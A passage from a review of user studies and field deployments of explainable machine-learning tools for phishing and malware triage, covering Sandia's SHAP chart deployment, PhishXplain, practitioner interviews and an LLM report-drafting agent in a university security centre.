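A low number is good in the middle column but bad in the last one, where the warning was wrong. According to the paper's abstract, counterfactual explanations reduced false-positive rates. But fewer people who saw them continued to the harmless site, so if anything these warnings made a false alarm harder to overrule. The difference between the styles was not statistically significant in either column.

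The warning on the genuine email was a false alarm, but the reason it gave was true, since the link's text did differ from its destination. PiMRef's false alarms also gave true reasons for wrong verdicts.

The researchers started with 13 language models, rejected several that produced vague or invented reasons, and read and checked the final explanations before using them. A product that generates thousands of warnings a day can't have a person check each one, so its explanations might work less well than those in the experiment.

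### Marking the evidence on the page

Of these experiments, Saha Roy and colleagues' test of PhishXplain comes closest to testing located evidence. The tool draws boxes around suspicious parts of a phishing website and explains each one. Its language model is described in the section on written explanations. The 150 participants were Prolific users in the United States. Half saw PhishXplain's warnings for four phishing sites, and half saw generic warnings in the style of Google Safe Browsing, so both groups knew the verdict. After each warning, participants had to write down why the site was suspicious, and they could look at the warning again before answering.

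Everyone then judged screenshots of eight new sites, four phishing and four legitimate, with no warning at all. The site-by-site counts give these averages:

| Group | Phishing sites recognised | Legitimate sites recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings with marked evidence | 87% | 74% |
| Generic warnings | 60% | 65% |

People who had seen marked evidence were significantly better at recognising phishing. The gap was largest for a fake Netflix page, which 91% of them recognised, compared with 52% of the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly on legitimate sites. People who had seen the evidence also named more real signs of phishing, an average of 7.8 across the four phishing sites compared with 5.5 in the other group.

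These results show that marked examples can teach people what to look for. The researchers chose test sites that shared features with the sites in the warnings, such as a misleading address or a request for sensitive information, so they tested whether people could apply a lesson minutes after learning it. They didn't measure whether the boxes helped anyone judge the flagged site itself, as an analyst must in triage. All four warnings were correct, so the experiment also can't show whether marked evidence leads to over-reliance.

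Participants who already knew a lot about security gained very little from marked evidence. Saha Roy and colleagues had first tested everyone's security knowledge. Among the least knowledgeable, those who saw generic warnings averaged 5.0 out of 8 on the test sites, and those who saw marked evidence averaged 6.8. Among the most knowledgeable, the averages were 7.3 and 7.5. The most knowledgeable participants had little room to improve, and each subgroup had only 12 to 16 members. Marked evidence could still help experts with harder cases.

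### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Most explanation tools make mistakes, so an experiment with only correct advice gives an optimistic result. Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* with 489 Prolific users, who judged emails with and without guidance. One group received generic advice about phishing. A second received advice that was based on each email's features and always accurate, and a third received a realistic version that was sometimes inaccurate.

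Advice about the specific email worked better than generic advice, but inaccurate advice could lower people's accuracy. The study tested written guidance for ordinary users rather than showing analysts where the evidence was, but its design is a good model for testing an analyst's tool because it separates the benefit of an ideal explanation from that of one a real system could produce.

Whether imperfect advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much damage each error does:

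```
advice helps on average if   share wrong  <  gain / (gain + loss)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that correct advice raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 45. The advice then raises accuracy overall only if less than a quarter of it is wrong, because 15 / (15 + 45) = 0.25. This formula treats every mistake as equally serious. A team that fears missed malware more than false alarms should calculate the gain and loss separately for each kind of error.

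### Why the results differ

The experiments reach such different results partly because they compare different things:

| Experiment | What the comparison group had | What the evidence added | Wrong verdicts or advice | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stites and colleagues | The verdict | Three or seven features | 12% or 50% | Accuracy and time |
| Gutzwiller and colleagues | No verdict | A picture of the file's contents | Not applicable | Detection of malware |
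| Stavrakas and colleagues | No verdict | Lookups, or a verdict with a summary | Not reported | Accuracy |
| Cau and colleagues | The verdict and an expert's reason | A reason from a language model | One warning in three | Links followed |
| Saha Roy and colleagues | The verdict | Marked parts of the page | None | Accuracy on later sites |
| Saka and colleagues | Generic advice | Advice about the email | Some, in one group | Accuracy and confidence |

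A vendor who reports that analysts do better with an "explainable" tool than with no tool hasn't shown that the explanation helped, because even a large gain may come mostly from the verdict. Smith and colleagues note that most earlier studies found people did better with a model's verdict than without one, while studies of adding SHAP values gave inconsistent results. In one, the values made no difference to people who could already see the features and the model's confidence. In another, they improved people's judgements of the model.

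Greco and colleagues found that giving a reason helped when all participants saw the verdict. Their participants had just clicked a link while thinking about something else, and the warning had to persuade them to stop, whereas Sandia's participants were already trying to decide whether each email was spam. A reason may be more useful for getting someone's attention than for improving a judgement they are already making.

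Evidence can also raise accuracy by adding a fact that the person doesn't have, such as the age of a domain. Located evidence mostly saves the analyst from searching for something already in the email or PDF. An analyst with the supplier email open can find both domains, and an analyst with the right program can read the script in the blank-page PDF. Any benefit might therefore appear in the time taken more than in accuracy. Sandia's experiment couldn't detect a time saving of this kind, because its participants had no file to search and the features only gave them more to read.

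A shorter decision time isn't always an improvement. In Sandia's experiment, people answered faster when they agreed with the model than when they disagreed. If an explanation makes people accept more verdicts, the average time may fall only because fewer people stop to check. Researchers should therefore report times separately for right and wrong verdicts, along with how often people accepted each kind.

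Confidence and trust are even weaker substitutes for accuracy. Sandia's participants rated their trust in the 50% accurate model at 29.4 out of 40 and in the 88% accurate model at 29.2, although the first model was no better than chance. In the experiment by Cau and colleagues, people found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts' warnings, yet they continued to phishing sites most often after seeing Llama's feature-based warnings.

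PhishXplain's users were more accurate than the other group and reported more confidence (3.83 out of 5 against 2.77). The researchers call the gain in confidence significant, but they report only p < 0.015, which doesn't establish that it met their threshold of 0.0125. Extra confidence is useful only if people feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong. Stavrakas and colleagues found this pattern in the group given the verdict and summary, which was the most confident group overall but was less confident about the few emails it got wrong.

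Over-reliance is hard to measure because good classifiers make few errors. Suppose people who see only the verdict notice half of the missed threats, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% in a separate group that also sees explanations. By the usual formula, each group has to make nearly 400 decisions about missed threats. If the classifier misses 1% of malicious files, each group would need almost 40,000 malicious files, so researchers have to add errors deliberately. They should use files the classifier actually got wrong, with the explanations it gave, instead of reversing labels as Sandia did.

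The results also depend on who takes part. Unlike Sandia's online volunteers, analysts know which signs are common in harmless files, can open the artifact and have other tools to consult. They might ignore a poor explanation that would mislead a novice. They might also ignore a good one because they have a quicker way to check, as Sandia's later deployment with a live security team suggests. But experts can still rely too much on a verdict. The professional analysts in Bono's Microsoft trial missed threats far more often when the agent had wrongly called them benign.

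## What happened when security teams were given explanations

Researchers can make sure that participants in an experiment see an explanation, but analysts at work choose which tools to open and may never open it. Sandia's researchers studied that choice by giving a working security team a chart of the features behind each verdict.

### Sandia's deployment

The team's 11 analysts worked for a large company and took weekly turns as the main responder to alerts. Their classifier examined PDFs and macros, which are small programs inside office documents. The new tool used TreeSHAP to produce the chart of ten red and green bars described in the first section. The analysts already had an older, less organised explanation display, so the study compared two displays and had no period without explanations.

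Nyre-Yu and colleagues wanted to measure the effect without interrupting anyone. They added code to the file-scanning program to log clicks and cursor movements on the explanation. The incident tracking system already recorded when analysts viewed, promoted and closed each alert. The logs covered 36 days with the old display and 43 days with the new chart.

Of the 2,834 alerts in that time, the analysts promoted 17 to events, which receive a deeper investigation, and the published results cover only those 17:

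| | Old display | New chart |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logging | 36 | 43 |
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events for which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

Analysts opened an explanation for 22% of events before the change and 25% (two of eight) after it. With only eight events, the true share for the new chart could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. But the chart had clearly not become a routine step, because analysts worked on the other six events without it. For one of those six, they never opened the scanning program that contained the chart.

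The average rose from 85 to 724 minutes because one of the two events with the new chart stayed open for 1,396 minutes. The other was open for 52. These averages cover only events where someone opened an explanation. Across all closed events, the average fell from 3,449 minutes to 221, because one event in the first period stayed open for 21 days. Neither comparison measures the chart's effect on speed, because an event can stay open overnight while nobody works on it, and analysts may look for explanations mainly in hard cases, which take longer anyway.

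The logs can't measure accuracy either. They show that analysts agreed with the classifier on 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite verdict, but both could have been wrong, and the published results include no independent check of whether the files were malicious. The results also leave out the 2,817 alerts that the analysts didn't promote, which is where any missed threat would be.

To measure confidence, the researchers sent the analysts a 16-item questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but only one analyst completed it. *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account, claims in its abstract that the tools increased trust, which one completed questionnaire cannot support. The 2022 paper says only that such tools are "intended to" increase trust. Both abstracts report that accuracy did not improve, but the study could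 not have detected an improvement.

Running the logs for longer would have helped little. Eight promoted events in 43 days is about 68 a year, or 17 a year with explanations if analysts open the chart for a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95%, researchers need about 430 decisions with explanations and as many without. At 17 a year, this team would take about 25 years to collect the decisions with explanations.

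### Why the analysts rarely opened the chart

The chart was in a collapsible menu in the scanning program, outside the incident dashboard where the analysts recorded their conclusions. The researchers had expected this placement to reduce use and ran a one-day training session, but some analysts missed the session and gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

The analysts also had sources they already trusted, such as the file itself and data displays that developers had built from analysts' feedback. Because detectors often disagree about the files that reach analysts, working out one detector's reasons takes time and may not help much in judging the file. Nyre-Yu and colleagues add that following the same manual steps for every alert, regardless of its source, may help analysts stay consistent and avoid bias.

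The analysts' job was to decide whether a file was a threat, not to check the model, which was maintained mostly by other people. The researchers had assumed that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage, and they now call this "a false premise".

These reasons call for different remedies. Moving the chart into the dashboard should increase its use if the main problem was its location, but would only add clutter if it showed information analysts don't look for. The deployment doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A follow-up could put the chart in the dashboard for some alerts and the suspicious script or header line there for others, then compare how often analysts use each.

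Nyre-Yu and colleagues also conclude that the analysts seemed to trust the classifier so much that they didn't look into the reasons for its verdicts. The high rate of agreement could reflect that trust, but the analysts could just as easily have paid little attention to the verdict and reached the same answer from the file.

In slides for a 2022 symposium, Elizabeth Morris, one of the paper's authors, calls the deployment a failure because the incident handlers hardly used the tool. Morris recommends testing the idea of a tool before building it, and using a small pilot to test its location.

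### What the model maintainers asked for

The researchers then interviewed three model maintainers, who do check the model, for an hour each. One had helped create the underlying models. Another had worked as an analyst and helped make the model usable for analysts. The third developed the classifiers and retrained them every week or month.

A maintainer looks for wrong verdicts and borderline cases, judges whether each file is malicious, and then decides whether to add it to the training data. Judging a file sometimes means repeating the analyst's investigation. An explanation helps the maintainer see which features led the model to a wrong verdict and look for better ones.

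The maintainers wanted much more than the ten bars. The table lists their main requests, with invented entries for the blank-page PDF:

| Request | What the tool might show |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Malicious score 0.95, threshold 0.50 |
| Plain definitions of features | "contains_text = 0" means fewer than 50 characters of text |
| Totals for and against | +0.91 towards malicious, −0.06 towards benign |
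| Typical values | Text length 0, in the lowest 2% of benign PDFs |
| Similar cases | Three recent PDFs that run a script on opening, with the analysts' decisions |
| The content that triggered a feature | The script in object 6 and the opening action that runs it |

All three maintainers noticed that the chart left out the model's confidence. They thought it would be hard to evaluate a verdict critically without it.

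The totals matter because the model had hundreds of features and the chart showed ten. If those ten added up to +0.50 towards malicious and the rest to −0.45, the chart would look decisive even though the evidence was almost evenly balanced. A line with the two totals would show this without listing every feature.

The hypothesis about located evidence comes from the request for triggering content. According to Nyre-Yu and colleagues, when a feature reflects something "present (or missing)" in an email or PDF, showing analysts that evidence would improve their confidence and efficiency. The deployed tool showed feature names without the content behind them.

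The expectation that analysts would benefit came from interviews with three maintainers, only one of whom had an analyst's background. The researchers did not build the improved display or time anyone using it. The low use of the existing chart isn't evidence against the improved display, because the chart lacked the content the maintainers thought analysts needed.

The interviews also exposed a possible problem with training data. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but Sandia's studies found that people usually agree with the model. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict and the maintainer uses that decision as the correct label, retraining will reinforce the model's mistake. A record of the evidence the analyst checked would help the maintainer tell whether the analyst judged independently or just accepted the model's verdict.

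### Highlights inside the file

In *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), Suh, Li and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, describe a neural network that predicts whether Python source code implements machine learning. Analysts can use the predictions to find code that needs extra testing. The team's tool used SHAP and LIME to highlight the words in the file that supported or contradicted each prediction, so users could see the evidence in place without going from a chart to the file.

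The users still struggled. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the prediction while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. The team had hoped two methods would be more reliable than one, but the disagreements confused users and may have made them distrust the model. Some users also couldn't tell the explanations from the model and expected SHAP and LIME to correct the classifier's mistakes automatically.

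Users also found it a burden to go through the highlighted words in each file. One asked whether the model should be relying on "def" and "print", which appear in nearly all Python programs. That question is useful to a developer, but it does little to help an analyst assess the file. The users asked for higher-level explanations that would not interrupt their work.

So evidence in the right place can still be too fine-grained. In the blank-page PDF, highlighting every occurrence of "/JS" would be like highlighting "def". An analyst can check a larger unit, such as the chain from the opening action to the script. A tool should also use a single attribution method, chosen after testing its fidelity, so that the analyst doesn't have to decide between two conflicting explanations.

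Suh and colleagues reported that users and stakeholders welcomed having any explanation and that it increased their confidence in using AI. These impressions came from demonstrations, and the team had not carried out a formal evaluation, so their account is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

### What practitioners say they want

Interviews reach more organisations than a single deployment can, but they mostly record what people expect. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two had the job title of analyst, and seven were managers. The researchers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

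| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had come across it before |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 |
| Similar examples | 16 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| The history of the file or address | 16 | 4 |

Most of the people who approved of highlighted features had never seen them in a security tool. Such approval is weak evidence that analysts will use an explanation because, as Sandia's logs show, an analyst can think one sounds helpful and still not open it during a shift.

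The interviews help explain the gap. Practitioners wanted explanations both to check whether the model was right and to understand the security event. Mink and colleagues found that existing methods mainly help with checking the model, whereas analysts also need context for deciding what to do next. One manager compared machine learning output to a car's warning light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

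Six participants would use confidence scores to judge whether the model was correct, but nobody mentioned using them to understand the event. One manager suggested investigating by hand whenever confidence fell below 70%. A researcher said that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer. A score can therefore help analysts decide which alerts need a closer look, but it doesn't show them what to inspect in the PDF.

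Similar cases serve both purposes if the tool selects them carefully. Participants wanted examples from their own environment and from recent months, because attackers change their methods. For the supplier email, last month's messages about Norbury invoices would be more useful than the closest match in a worldwide collection.

Some participants feared that explanations would create more work or overload them with information. They suggested short visual summaries with further detail on request. They also worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and one wanted tools to warn users that the model can be mistaken. But their most common complaint about machine learning was the number of false alarms, which better explanations do not reduce.

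A newer survey supports this, though its evidence is weaker. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, report that many security professionals had little or no experience with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. They blamed a lack of awareness, poor integration with existing tools and the methods' apparent complexity. Respondents most valued confidence scores, links to known attackers or past incidents, and the contribution of each feature. They also preferred charts to long text, whereas Suh and colleagues found typical explanation charts too demanding for users.

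The survey received 236 responses, but people had used generative AI to write some of them. Three researchers reviewed the responses and kept only those they judged to be human-written. They don't say how many remained or give percentages for the preferences, so the survey can't show how common these views are.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. As practitioners delegated more work to language models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people would miss through over-reliance. The researchers had listed over-reliance among five risks for participants to assess, so the interviews partly prompted this concern.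 Still, analysts in Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent missed more threats when the agent called them benign.

### Evidence that analysts could put in their own reports

The best recent evidence on how analysts use explanations at work comes from a 14-month study in a university's security operations centre. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students worked there as analysts. That experience led to the Companion, a language-model agent that looks up information about an alert and drafts the report an analyst needs to close it. Most of the alerts in the paper concern network traffic, not emails or PDFs.

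At first the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In their own reports, the analysts always attached screenshots from the services they had consulted, so the students added a program that opens the page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot of it. The language model could write only text, so it could not have generated the image.

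Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of those 105 tickets. Its share of the centre's tickets rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

Three tickets are too few for a proper comparison, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and the students revised its report layout in July, so the screenshots may not account for the whole rise. But the students noticed a clear change in attitude when the screenshots were introduced.

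Analysts at Sandia and those using the Companion both had to justify their decisions. Companion users could put its screenshots straight into a report, which Sandia's analysts could not do with a bar labelled "pdf text keyword view". For a PDF, the equivalent of a screenshot would be an extract of the decoded script with its object number, ready to copy into the ticket.

Analysts sometimes used the Companion's evidence without agreeing with its verdict. They reused at least part of its text in 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72. When its verdict was inconclusive, they often decided using local knowledge. For example, they closed 15 inconclusive alerts for a type of network tunnel as benign because students at the university often set up such tunnels, a fact that an explanation of the model would not have included.

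Real evidence did not prevent every mistake. In one case, the alert's reference notes linked to a known piece of malware, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer in question and also looked it up. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but irrelevant, so an analyst has to check how the evidence relates to the case as well as where it came from.

Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that the analysts did not trust the Companion too much, but the verdict counts are less reassuring. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, though they changed seven of its 30 malicious verdicts to benign. The benign verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed a missed attack.

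The time savings are also uncertain. The three main users believed the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, having earlier estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and another in a median of 7.6 minutes, having estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, although they had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The centre had no record of how long manual work took.

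### Different screens for different jobs

Analysts and maintainers need different information, so one screen is unlikely to suit both. For the supplier email, a tool could divide the evidence like this:

```
Incident dashboard, beside the verdict
   From       billing@parcel-notes.example
   Reply-To   norbury.accounts@quickpost.example
   History    no earlier mail from this sender in 24 months
   Against    SPF, DKIM and DMARC passed for parcel-notes.example

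One click away
   the full message, similar recent cases, the model's confidence,
   and a button that copies the evidence into the report

Maintainer's tool
   every feature with its definition, raw value and attribution,
   totals for and against, and searches across many alerts
```

The analyst starts with four facts about the message and doesn't have to interpret an attribution. The maintainer gets the details needed to diagnose a classifier error. Someone who does both jobs, like one of Sandia's interviewees, can switch between the screens.

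The "Against" line keeps a short display from being one-sided. If the classifier had called the supplier email benign, the line would show the mismatched domains instead, and the analyst would see a reason to doubt the verdict without searching for it. How many facts to show first is still a guess, because neither the interviews nor the field studies tested different amounts. Analysts might want more facts for an unfamiliar type of attack than for a routine invoice.

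Nyre-Yu and colleagues did not settle how analysts could help improve explanations without interrupting their work. One way may be to compare each draft with the report the analyst filed, as Banstola and colleagues did, to see what the analyst kept, removed or added. A PDF tool could do the same with located evidence. If analysts repeatedly delete the line about missing fonts from alerts on scanned documents, the maintainer learns, without a questionnaire, that the feature is misleading for scans.
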